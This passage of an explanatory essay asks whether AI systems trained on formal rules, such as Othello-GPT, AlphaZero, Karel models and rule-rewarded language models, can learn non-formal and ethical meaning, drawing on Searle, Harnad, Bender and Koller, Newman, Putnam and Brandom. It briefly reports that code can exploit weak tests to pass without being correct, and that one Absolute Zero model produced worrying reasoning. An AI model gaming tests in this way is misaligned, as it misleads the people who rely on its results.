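# Can AI systems trained on formal rules learn meanings that are not formal, including ethical ones?

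## What the question asks

Many machine-learning systems learn in environments where fixed rules determine every outcome. The rules of a board game determine which moves are legal and who has won, a proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a proof, and a program passes or fails its tests. Rules like these do not determine how ordinary words apply, such as what counts as "water" or whether an act was "cruel". Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a system that learns from such rules can acquire meanings the rules do not contain, especially ethical ones, and about what would count as evidence that it had. The two sides often have in mind different systems, different senses of "meaning" and different standards for acquiring one, so it helps to distinguish these before answering the question.

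### Closed settings

A closed setting is a training environment whose rules fix every legal move and every score. Othello is a clear example. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins. Anyone with the list of moves so far can work out the whole board, and from the board every legal next move.

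A programming language can be closed in the same way. In Karel, a language for teaching beginners, programs move a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used a version with five commands: step forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick up a marker. Each command has exactly one effect on any given grid (a step towards an obstacle leaves the robot where it is), so a program and a starting grid together determine everything that happens.

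Mathematics with checkable answers is looser. A model may write pages of English on the way to a solution, but the scoring rule compares only the final number with the correct one. In a stricter variant, a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where a program can check correctness automatically: mathematics, code, formal logic, games, and factual questions that a database lookup can answer. Factual questions don't fit neatly into a closed setting. A lookup rule determines the score for "What is the capital of France?", but it relies on a fact about the world that somebody put into the database.

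### How systems learn there

Language models learn mainly by next-token prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes this task as predicting which token (a word or piece of a word) is most likely to follow a given sequence. The tokens need not come from a human language. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The network started from random weights and received only lists of moves, with no picture of the board, no statement of the rules, and no hint that square C4 lies below B4. Training rewarded legal continuations, regardless of who won. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) contrasts Othello-GPT on this point with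 AlphaZero, a program DeepMind built to win.

AlphaZero learned by self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game and a neural network with random parameters θ. For each board position the network outputs a probability for every move, **p**, and an estimate v of the final result. A search procedure tries out promising continuations and returns improved move probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides of a game with these, and the rules score the last position as z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then reduces the quantity

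l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. Within four hours the chess version was outperforming Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, trains language models on scores that a rule computes, such as whether an answer matches or a program passes its tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI had its model write 16 answers to each question and scored each by rule. The training algorithm then compares each score r with its group's scores by computing (r − mean) / (standard deviation). If 4 of the 16 answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct ones get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about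 −0.6, and the update makes answers like the correct ones more likely. With this method, DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Such a reward is exact only about whether an answer passes the check, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that code can exploit weak tests and pass them without being correct.

### Form, meaning and logic

Form is the symbols and the patterns in which they occur, apart from what they stand for. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language. In human speech, that something is what the speaker intends to communicate. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a symbol comes to stand for something.

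Programs have a more limited kind of meaning, called formal semantics, which is defined entirely within a system of rules. Jin and Rinard define a program's meaning as the collection of its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states the program passes through on a given input. By that definition, "turn left, turn left" and "turn right, turn right" differ in meaning, though both leave the robot facing the same way. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program by its inputs and outputs alone, and a definition of that type would give the two Karel programs the same meaning.

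Non-logical meaning is content that neither logic nor the rules of the setting fix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* (2005) contrasts two sentences. "If Socrates is human and mortal, then he is mortal" is true whatever "human" and "mortal" mean. "If Socrates is orange, then he is colored" seems just as certain, but it depends on what "orange" means. The Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) gives a similar example. If California is west of New York, then New York is east of California, which follows from the meanings of "east" and "west" rather than from logic. On some theories, a word's meaning consists in the inferences it supports.

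One influential account of the difference is that logic ignores which objects are which. Tarski (1986) reached this account in *What are Logical Notions?* by extending Felix Klein's nineteenth-century method of sorting geometries by the transformations that leave their notions intact. Euclidean notions survive any uniform enlargement or shrinking, so no Euclidean notion separates a centimetre from a yard. If we also allow distortions that keep straight lines straight and points in their order along them, all triangles become alike. If we allow any continuous bending, triangles and circles become alike too. Tarski allowed every one-to-one reshuffling of all the objects in the world, and called the notions that still survive "logical".

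Very little stays the same under every reshuffling of objects. No individual object does, since a reshuffling can always put another in its place. The only classes that do are the class of everything and the empty class. Four relations between two individuals also do: the relation that always holds, the one that never holds, identity and difference. A reshuffling preserves how many members a class has, but not which ones they are. "All" passes the test because if every A is a B, whatever replaces an A also replaces a B. "Water" and "cruel" fail, since a reshuffling can swap the water in a glass with a stone, or a beating with a haircut.

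The exact border is still disputed. Bonnay argues that the test lets in too many operations. When Tarski asked whether mathematical notions are logical, he answered "As you wish", because the answer depends on how one builds set theory. This dispute doesn't affect "water" or "cruel", which are clearly not formal.

Closed settings, such as games, fall between logic and the world. As Silver and colleagues point out, rotating or reflecting the board leaves the rules of Go unchanged, whereas chess lacks that symmetry because pawns only move forward. The rules of a game therefore determine much that logic leaves open, such as which points are neighbours, but not what the pieces are. Go played with stones on a wooden board is isomorphic to Go played with bottle caps on a chalk grid, meaning that a one-to-one matching between them preserves every relation. No one could tell from a record of the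 moves which of the two produced it.

### What a system might acquire, and how well

The easiest content for a system to learn in a closed setting would be the state of its own game, such as where the discs lie or which way the robot faces. This is formal semantics, and the rules determine all of it. The system might or might not also learn about things outside the game, such as what a disc is or what "water" applies to. A third kind, ethical content, is the meaning of words such as "wrong", "owed" or "cruel", including their bearing on what to do. Someone could reliably sort acts into cruel and harmless yet see no reason to refrain from any of them, and many people would deny that such a person fully understood the word "cruel".

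Ethical words are also hard to define in the way formal rules require. The Topos Institute illustrates the general problem with an example about a cat. "It's a cat" is a good reason to conclude "It has four legs", until we learn that it lost a leg. Similarly, if a man broke his promise, that is a good reason to think he did wrong, until we learn that he broke it because he stopped to pull a child from a river. Nobody has a complete list of such exceptions to put into a scoring program.

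A system can acquire any of this content to different degrees, the lowest of which is predicting correctly. After training, Othello-GPT's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. But good prediction alone does little to show that a system has learned more than that. Millière and Buckner cite a machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, now known as Blockhead, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous prepared table. Its replies are impeccable, but most philosophers agree that it has no intelligence.

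A stronger grade is representing the content internally. To look for the board inside Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given property from a network's internal activity. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the internal activity so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and the moves the network predicted as legal changed to match the altered board. This is evidence of a world model, an internal representation of the states that produce the data rather than of surface patterns in the data. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later findings that the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to predict moves.

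The most demanding grade is using the content in new cases. Li and colleagues retrained the network without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. Jin and Rinard trained a model on programs of six to ten commands and also tested it on shorter ones, where it could not just recall an example. But an unseen opening is only a small change from the training games. A different board game was too large a change for AlphaZero. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), an AlphaZero network that has mastered shogi cannot play Go well.

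All of these results concern the state of the system's own game. A model could do well at every grade there and still fail at every grade in ethics. We would need separate evidence that it can predict people's moral verdicts, that it represents what makes an act cruel, and that it can recognise cruelty in an unfamiliar form.

### Rule-only and text-pretrained models

AlphaZero and Othello-GPT are rule-only models: they learned only from data from a closed setting, with no human prose. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a text-pretrained model, because it learned from human text before its rule-based training. The "Zero" in a model's name does not always mean that it started without human text. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that invents its own coding problems, solves them, and uses a Python interpreter to check the results, all without external data. But the system was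 built on existing language models, including Qwen and Llama, which had already learned from a great deal of human writing. One Llama version occasionally produced worrying lines of reasoning, which the researchers call an "uh-oh moment". A Python interpreter doesn't produce sentences like these, so at least the vocabulary must have come from the earlier text.

Prior training on human text may not help a model learn the state of a game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, with and without prior language training. After only 2,000 random games, all except Mistral made more illegal moves with the language training than without it. After training on the full dataset, every version had an error rate below 0.1%.

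Human writing is full of praise, blame, excuses and apologies, so a text-pretrained model may already have ethical content before rule-based training begins. The question is then whether that training preserves, sharpens or damages it. If such a model makes a sensible moral remark after training on code, that is not evidence that code teaches morals. A model trained only on rules has no human writing to learn from, so any ethical content would have to come from the rules. DeepSeek-AI's procedure reflects the difficulty of getting ethical content from rules. The company scored mathematics, code and logic by rule, but to score harmlessness it trained a second model on responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

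### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

A small game illustrates these distinctions. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. They play once and never meet again, so neither retaliation nor reputation can affect their choices. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
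|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The row player therefore does better by defecting in either case, and the same is true for the column player. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

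The matrix is a closed setting that a model trained only on the rules could master. The model could predict every payoff, represent the table internally and handle new payoffs ranked in the same order. If its only reward were its own payoff, it would tend to settle on defection. It would still have no way to find out whether a 5 stands for dollars, meals or years of freedom, and nothing in its training would bear on whether defecting against someone who cooperated wrongs that person. Renaming the moves "A" and "B" would not affect this model, but it might affect one pretrained on text, because "cooperate" and "defect" carry approval and blame in ordinary prose, and a model could choose "cooperate" because of the word's association with approval.

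Cooperation does not always deserve approval either. The same numbers can describe two firms deciding whether to keep to a price-fixing deal, where "cooperate" means overcharging their customers. One could add the customers as a third player with their own payoffs, but the judgement that their losses should count comes from outside the table.

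## The view that form alone cannot give meaning

Many philosophers and linguists hold that working with symbols can never by itself teach a system what the symbols are about. If they are right, a model trained only on the moves of a game could master the game and still understand nothing outside it, let alone cruelty or fairness. They support this view with thought experiments about people, and in one case an octopus, who handle symbols they cannot interpret, and with a mathematical argument that does not depend on intuitions about understanding.

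### Symbols without understanding

The best-known thought experiment is the Chinese room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) aimed it at programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's programs could give answers of that kind.

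Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand, locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. He has everything the program gives a computer, so Searle concluded that a computer running the program doesn't understand the story either.

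Searle thought that machines can think, since he regarded human beings as machines, and he allowed that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours might think too. But he argued that running a program is never enough on its own. Even a program that simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese, in his view, because a man could do the same job without understanding the language, by opening and closing valves on a network of water pipes.

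Researchers at Berkeley replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But a person could also memorise a chess program and carry out its calculations without knowing that they had anything to do with chess, and the resulting moves might still beat a champion. So a procedure in someone's head can have an ability that the person lacks. Searle could respond that playing well is different from understanding, but the thought experiment was supposed to establish that difference.

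Researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle pointed out that by adding causal contact with the world, they conceded that handling symbols is not enough. He didn't think the contact would help, since the man in the room would receive the camera's signals as more symbols he could not read.

If Searle is right, no program understands anything, whether it learned from board games, human prose or a camera. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect less of a model trained only on formal rules than of one pretrained on text, and no experiment on what a model has learned could provide evidence against his argument.

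### From symbols to things

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, not just to the people who read its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Adults might just manage it, as cryptologists sometimes decipher ancient languages, because they already have a language and some idea of what people write about. Someone learning a first language this way would have nothing to start from, since each definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. Harnad added that all of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary.

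Harnad's solution starts from the senses. A system first copies what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, and uses the copies to judge how alike two things look. It then learns which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn them. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, the system can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and it could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

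A similar scheme might partly explain the meaning of "cruel". A system that had grounded "pain" and "enjoy" could define one sort of cruelty as enjoying another's pain, and then recognise new cases. But this would only explain how the word picks out acts, not why an act's cruelty is a reason against doing it.

Harnad confined his problem to symbol systems, which he defined strictly as systems that manipulate tokens by explicit rules and can systematically combine them into larger expressions. He did not think neural networks met this definition. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that his problem therefore concerns only symbolic AI, whereas Searle's argument also covers neural networks. Strictly speaking, Harnad's 1990 argument does not apply to Othello-GPT or today's language models.

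More recent work applies the idea more widely. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats text as ungrounded in the same way as symbols. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) extends the point to any system whose representations have statistical links to one another but no links to things in the world. It reports that in 2024 Harnad rejected the idea that training on pictures solves the problem. In his view, it replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image dictionary, in which the images are again only statistical codes. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier scheme, where a network learns to name horses from the images they produce. Unlike the word "horse", a photograph of a horse is partly caused by a horse and preserves something of its shape.

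Bender and Koller used the grounding problem to predict that an imitator that never learned what words refer to will eventually give itself away, because people always have new things to talk about. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it falls back on something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no stock phrase that would help.

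Michael (2020) explains in *To Dissect an Octopus* that the Chinese room differs from Bender and Koller's octopus because its imitation is perfect by assumption. Bender and Koller claim that a system can't learn to imitate perfectly from form alone. This makes their claim easier to test, and some of their predictions soon failed. When they asked the language model GPT-2 for help against a bear, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They also doubted that any pure language model could do simple arithmetic. The blogger Gwern Branwen then tried several of their prompts on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about bears. Michael argues that the scenarios were only illustrations and that Bender and Koller actually claim that *some* test would expose the octopus. On that reading the failed predictions don't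 refute the claim, but it becomes so weak that almost no result could.

GPT-3 also learned partly from text by people who knew about bears, a resource that a model trained only on rules lacks. Suppose instead that the cable carried only Othello moves. The octopus could play forever without anyone noticing, because the moves determine everything that matters to the game. Its ignorance would show only when someone put a real, unlabeled board in front of it and asked it to place a disc on a particular square.

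### Structure fixes content only up to relabelling

The mathematical argument explains why the octopus would fail with the real board. The mathematician Max Newman developed a version of it against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) defines sameness of structure as isomorphism, which the first section explained. Newman's example was a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted. The map has the same structure as the group, though its dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

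Suppose the group has four members, each of whom knows exactly two of the others, so that the map forms a ring. Newman saw that any four things can form this structure. A kettle, a shoe, a pear and the moon form it under a relation that holds between kettle and shoe, shoe and pear, pear and moon, and moon and kettle. If a relation is just a list of pairs, a suitable one always exists. Someone who knows only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure therefore knows hardly anything except how many things there are.

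In *Models and Reality* (1980), the philosopher Hilary Putnam drew a similar conclusion about language, starting from a result that the logician Thoralf Skolem presented in 1922. The usual axioms of set theory imply that some sets are too large to count off as 1, 2, 3 and so on. Yet if the axioms are true of anything, they are also true of a collection that can be counted off in this way, so they do not determine what they are about. Putnam extended this argument to a formal theory of all of science. Even if such a theory agreed with every observation, more than one way of matching its words to things would make it true.

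The simplest form of the argument uses a reshuffling of objects instead of Skolem's theorem:

1. Take all the sentences or records that a learner receives, and an interpretation that makes them true. The interpretation assigns an object to each name, and to each predicate the objects it applies to.
2. Choose any one-to-one reshuffling of the objects.
3. Build a second interpretation in which each name stands for the object that replaces its old one, and adjust the predicates to match.
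4. Every true sentence remains true, because the names and predicates have moved together.
5. More sentences of the same kind do not help, because the same reshuffling works for them as well.
6. A learner that has only the sentences therefore has no basis for choosing between the interpretations.

For example, suppose Rex is a dog and Tom is a cat, and the learner receives "Rex barks", "Tom does not bark" and "Rex chases Tom". Now suppose instead that "Rex" names the cat, "Tom" names the dog, "barks" means *meows*, and "chases" means *is chased by*. All three sentences are still true. The names and verbs have all changed meaning, but "not" has kept its meaning, as Tarski's test for logical notions would lead us to expect.

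### Othello from the moves alone

Othello shows how this works with real training data. Standard notation labels the columns a to h and the rows 1 to 8. White starts with discs on d4 and e5 and Black with discs on e4 and d5, and Black moves first. Of the eight ways to turn or flip a square board, four swap the black and white starting discs and four leave the starting position unchanged. The table shows what the four that leave it unchanged do to an opening, one possible reply and two of the corners.

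| Change to the board | Opening d3 | Reply c5 | Corner a1 | Corner a8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | d3 | c5 | a1 | a8 |
| Half-turn | e6 | f4 | h8 | h1 |
| Reflection in the a1–h8 diagonal | c4 | e3 | a1 | h1 |
| Reflection in the a8–h1 diagonal | f5 | d6 | h8 | a8 |

Black's only legal openings are d3, c4, f5 and e6, so the four changes turn each opening into all the others. (In the labelling that Li and colleagues used for Othello-GPT, C5 is an opening, but the argument is the same.)

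Suppose a computer generates games by choosing at random among the legal moves. A quarter of the games open at d3. White then has three legal replies, c3, c5 and e3, so one game in twelve begins d3 c5. The openings e6 f4, c4 e3 and f5 d6 are each just as common. Corresponding positions always offer the same number of legal moves, so every complete game has three counterparts that are exactly as likely.

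Suppose that someone renames all the squares before training, writing h8 for a1, e6 for d3, and so on, as if the board had made a half-turn. The possible games and their probabilities stay the same. No learner could detect the renaming, however clever it was and however many games it saw, so none can learn from the games that a1 is the top-left corner and h8 the bottom-right. A learner can tell those two corners from the other two, because a1 and h8 lie on the diagonal that holds the second player's starting discs, but it cannot tell a1 from h8, or a8 from h1. Nothing in the games suggests that the first player's discs are the dark ones, either.

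Games between people might be more informative. If most players opened at f5 out of habit, a learner could pick out f5 as the popular opening, but it still couldn't point to f5 on a table. Chess has no such symmetry, since the king and queen start on different squares and no turn or flip preserves the opening position. A learner could therefore find a unique role for every square. But Newman's point still holds, because other objects could always replace the whole set, as bottle caps can in Go.

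A network such as Othello-GPT can predict legal Othello moves equally well regardless of which corner of the board is which, but in ethics, what the moves stand for can matter a great deal.

### One matrix, two stories

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 or 2 and lowers the other player's by 3 or 4.

In one story, two friends play a parlour game for points. One of them defects, the other loses three or four points, and both laugh about it. In the other story, a flood has cut off two villages, and each has medicine that the other needs. Each village's head decides whether to send the medicine or keep it, and each head's payoff is the number of sick children who survive in their own village. Keeping the medicine saves one or two more children at home, and three or four more die in the other village.

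A learner rewarded only by its own payoff should defect in both cases. The moves and numbers are also the same in both, so the same training procedure, started from the same random values, would produce the same network. The network therefore cannot reflect any ethical difference between the stories.

One could reward the learner for the total payoff instead. It would then cooperate, since cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. But it would also give away points in the parlour game, where nobody has a duty to. Some people would also say that the head of a village has special duties to the children there, so even if we know the story, the right weighting of the payoffs is open to dispute.

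The matrix in the example may still contain something of ethical interest. A rule-only model could represent that mutual cooperation gives both players higher payoffs than mutual defection, and some philosophers think morality is largely about securing such gains.

A model pretrained on text could read the two stories and tell them apart, because "medicine" and "children" appear in very different contexts from "points" and "parlour", and the model can respond to that difference. There is a further dispute over whether this amounts to understanding what medicine is, or only to having a larger structure that could also be relabelled.

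### What assertions can teach

A learner might not need to know what its symbols stand for if it could work out which expressions have the same value. Programming languages provide a clear test. Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, without any examples of what the programs do when they run. They asked how such a model could execute a program.

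One reply is that programmers write tests into their code. In a line such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, the programmer states that two expressions have the same value. Since programmers mostly write tests that pass, the text contains evidence about what the code means. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn from this, provided its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret tests.

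Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much an ideal learner could learn about meaning from assertions. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, the text to its left and right. The learner can consult an *assertion oracle*, which answers any question of the form "Do e and e′ have the same value in κ?" The oracle gives the learner far more information than real text, which contains only the assertions that somebody happened to write.

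The learner must then *emulate* the language. A program μ, which can consult the oracle, turns each expression into a representation. A second program δ, without access to the oracle, receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the original expressions have the same value in that context. Its answer must be correct for every pair of valid expressions in every context, and the same μ and δ must work for every language in a given class.

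Theorem 1 shows that a language can be emulated if each expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic is an example, since "2+6" always has the value 8. In the proof, the program μ takes an expression e, goes through all strings in a fixed order from shortest to longest, and uses the oracle to check whether each one has the same value as e. It stops at the first match and returns that string's position in the list. If the first match for "2+6" is "8", the first match for "3+5" is too, so both expressions get the same number, while expressions with different values get different numbers. The search always ends because e itself is in the list.

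Theorem 2 covers languages in which an expression's value can depend on its context. Merrill and colleagues built a family of these languages from short Python programs. Each program defines a function `leq()`, which returns whether a number n is less than a constant M, and then prints either `leq()` or `True`. The program includes the value of n but not that of M, which is the same throughout any one language and may be infinite. To emulate the language, a learner has to determine for which n `leq()` and `True` have the same value.

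No learner can do this for the whole family. Suppose M is infinite, so the oracle answers "yes" for every n. The learner has to stop asking at some point, say after trying no n larger than 1,000. If M had been 1,001, it would have received the same answers and built the same representations. But at n = 1,001, `leq()` is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. The program δ has to give the same output in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The same failure occurs wherever the learner stops, because M could be a finite number just above the largest n it tried.

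The theorem sets a demanding standard, though, because the learner must be right about every n, however large. Merrill and colleagues point out in a footnote that the problem is easy once n has an upper limit. If n can be at most a million, the learner can ask about a number near the middle, discard half of the possibilities, and repeat. About 20 questions are enough to find M or show that it is above the limit. Real programs and conversations are finite, and people make mistakes about both.

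The learner fails because a finite number of observations can't settle a claim about infinitely many cases. A lack of grounding has little to do with it. Asking whether `leq()` equals `True` for a given n is the same as running the program and seeing what it prints. A human programmer who could run as many of these programs as she liked, but could not look up M, would be stuck too.

Even with a perfect oracle, the learner in Theorem 1 recovers meaning only up to relabelling. The number that μ returns for "2+6" shows which other expressions are equal to it, but does not connect the expression to eight of anything. Merrill and colleagues aim only for representations isomorphic to the underlying meanings, and they accept that an ungrounded system cannot understand meaning if understanding requires identifying things in the world.

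Neither theorem settles much about ethical language. The value of "He did wrong" changes when we learn that he broke a promise in order to save a child, so strong transparency fails and Theorem 1 does not apply. Theorem 2 is about a family of languages that Merrill and colleagues designed so that a learner would fail, and they do not claim to prove anything about English. An oracle is also harder to imagine for ethics than for code, since people disagree about which acts are equally wrong and there is no interpreter to run.

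### Does the argument prove too much?

The relabelling argument seems to apply to people as well. Newman directed it at a theory of human knowledge, and *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that it threatens every theory in which we perceive things through their effects on us. Everything we learn about water reaches the brain as patterns of nerve signals. If patterns can never determine what they are about, our word "water" has no definite meaning. But it does mean water, so either something besides structure helps to fix its meaning or the argument contains a mistake. David Chalmers denies that thinking requires sensory grounding.

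The obvious candidate for what form lacks is causation. On this view, "water" refers to water because water causes us to use the word. Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is one more set of sentences, and that we can reinterpret the word "causes" along with the rest. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *the incoherence of metaphysical realism*, causality, which was supposed to anchor language in reality, then becomes just another relation open to interpretation. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, a bibliography of the debate, reports that James Van Cleve and many others object that Putnam's reply begs the question against theories on which facts outside the mind determine reference. David Leech Anderson replied in 1993 that Van Cleve had misread the argument.

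David Lewis made the objection forcefully in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He argued that if causal links fix what our words refer to, they do so by existing, even if our theory of those links could be interpreted in another way. A rope holds a boat to the dock even if someone misinterprets the word "rope". Lewis himself preferred a different constraint, that when several interpretations fit what we say equally well, our words refer to the more natural classes of things. All samples of water, for example, form a more natural class than water before noon and stones afterwards. Newman had foreseen a move of this kind and disliked it, because he thought it would lead to sorting relations into important and trivial ones.

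If Lewis is right, the argument no longer threatens human thought. His preferred constraint, naturalness, also rules out the kettle and the moon, since a relation made up by listing pairs is as unnatural as a relation can be. But it doesn't settle the two worked examples. The top-left corner of a board is no more natural than the bottom-right. A parlour game and a shortage of medicine are both ordinary situations, so naturalness doesn't determine which one the matrix describes.

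A causal theory could distinguish them. If the payoffs in the training data came from real villages, the network's internal states might be about children's lives, while those of a network trained on the parlour game would be about points. Yet the two networks would be identical and would defect equally readily. We can perhaps accept that identical networks could mean different things by "coconut", but it is much harder to accept that one of them has grasped that withholding the medicine is wrong when this makes no difference to what it does.

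## The view that structure or function is enough for meaning

The relabelling argument shows that a learner with only symbols cannot tell which objects they stand for. That would rule out understanding if understanding a word meant picking out an object, but many philosophers think picking out objects is only a small part of understanding. Some hold that a word's meaning is the role it plays in reasoning. Chalmers argues that a being that had never sensed anything could still think about numbers, causes and itself. Others think that thoughts do need a link to things in the world, but that training can create one without cameras or limbs. These views lead to different predictions about a model trained only on rules, especially for words such as "wrong" and "cruel".

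### Meaning as a role in reasoning

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that some inferences, which philosophers call *material*, are good because of what their words mean, not because of their logical form. An example is "California is west of New York, therefore New York is east of California". Corfield, in *Brandom and material inference*, shows how these differ from formal inferences by swapping words. "A and B, therefore A" works whatever sentences we put in place of A and B. But if we replace "west of" with "larger than" and "east of" with "older than", we get "California is larger than New York, therefore New York is older than California". The conclusion does not follow, even though both statements are true.

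Sellars denied that the speaker relies on an unstated premise, "if X is west of Y, then Y is east of X", which would make the inference ordinary logic. A point in his favour is that someone who accepts "A" and "if A, then B" still has to take the step to "B". If that step needed a further premise, so would the next one, and nobody would ever reach a conclusion. People must therefore be able to make some good inferences without first stating why they are good.

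Robert Brandom built a general theory of meaning on this idea. *Articulating Reasons* (Brandom 1999) explains the content of words and thoughts by their role in reasoning, and treats inference as more basic than reference. On this theory, understanding "west" means knowing what follows from calling one place west of another, what would justify saying so, and what it rules out. A smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke, but the theory implies that it has no concept of smoke because it draws no conclusions from it.

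Logic has a modest role in this theory. The Topos Institute explains that it lets people state the inferences they already accept. Under the rule for "if", someone may assert "if A, then B" exactly when they may infer B from A. People who always infer "she should not work in a mine" from "she is a child" can then say "if she is a child, she should not work in a mine", and others can ask why. Without such sentences, they could act on their moral views but could hardly argue about them.

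Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply a theory of this type to language models. They point out that "justice" is meaningful although there is no object to point to, and that people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even "postage stamp" does not get its meaning from the stamps we have seen, since a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Its meaning therefore depends on the meanings of "payment" and "letter". When credit cards came to count as payment, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

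Piantadosi and Hill argue that models can learn such connections from text because human concepts produced the text, just as physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They cite research in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning how similar colours are to one another. They accept that such a model lacks something, as Bender and Koller's octopus does in not knowing what a coconut looks like. But they compare this to people once not knowing that water is H₂O. Those people still meant something by "water", and the chemistry only enriched that meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers thought that text alone could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language.

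Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, extend a similar theory to ethics. In their account, the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness, including impartiality and a standard for judging behaviour. A child learns some norms, links effort with reward, and gradually connects these ideas to the word "fair". They conclude that a language model grasps morality "in concept" even before its developers train it to behave well, because it also learns how such ideas are connected.

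### What a role leaves open

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that a word's role does not settle its meaning, even for a word as simple as "and". They grant that two rules could define it: from A and B together, one may infer "A and B", and from "A and B", one may infer either part. But an AND gate, an electronic component, has the same structure. Its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and 1 can stand for high voltage, a bright light or one state of anything else that has two. So the rules give "and" its meaning only if A and B are already claims that can be true or false.

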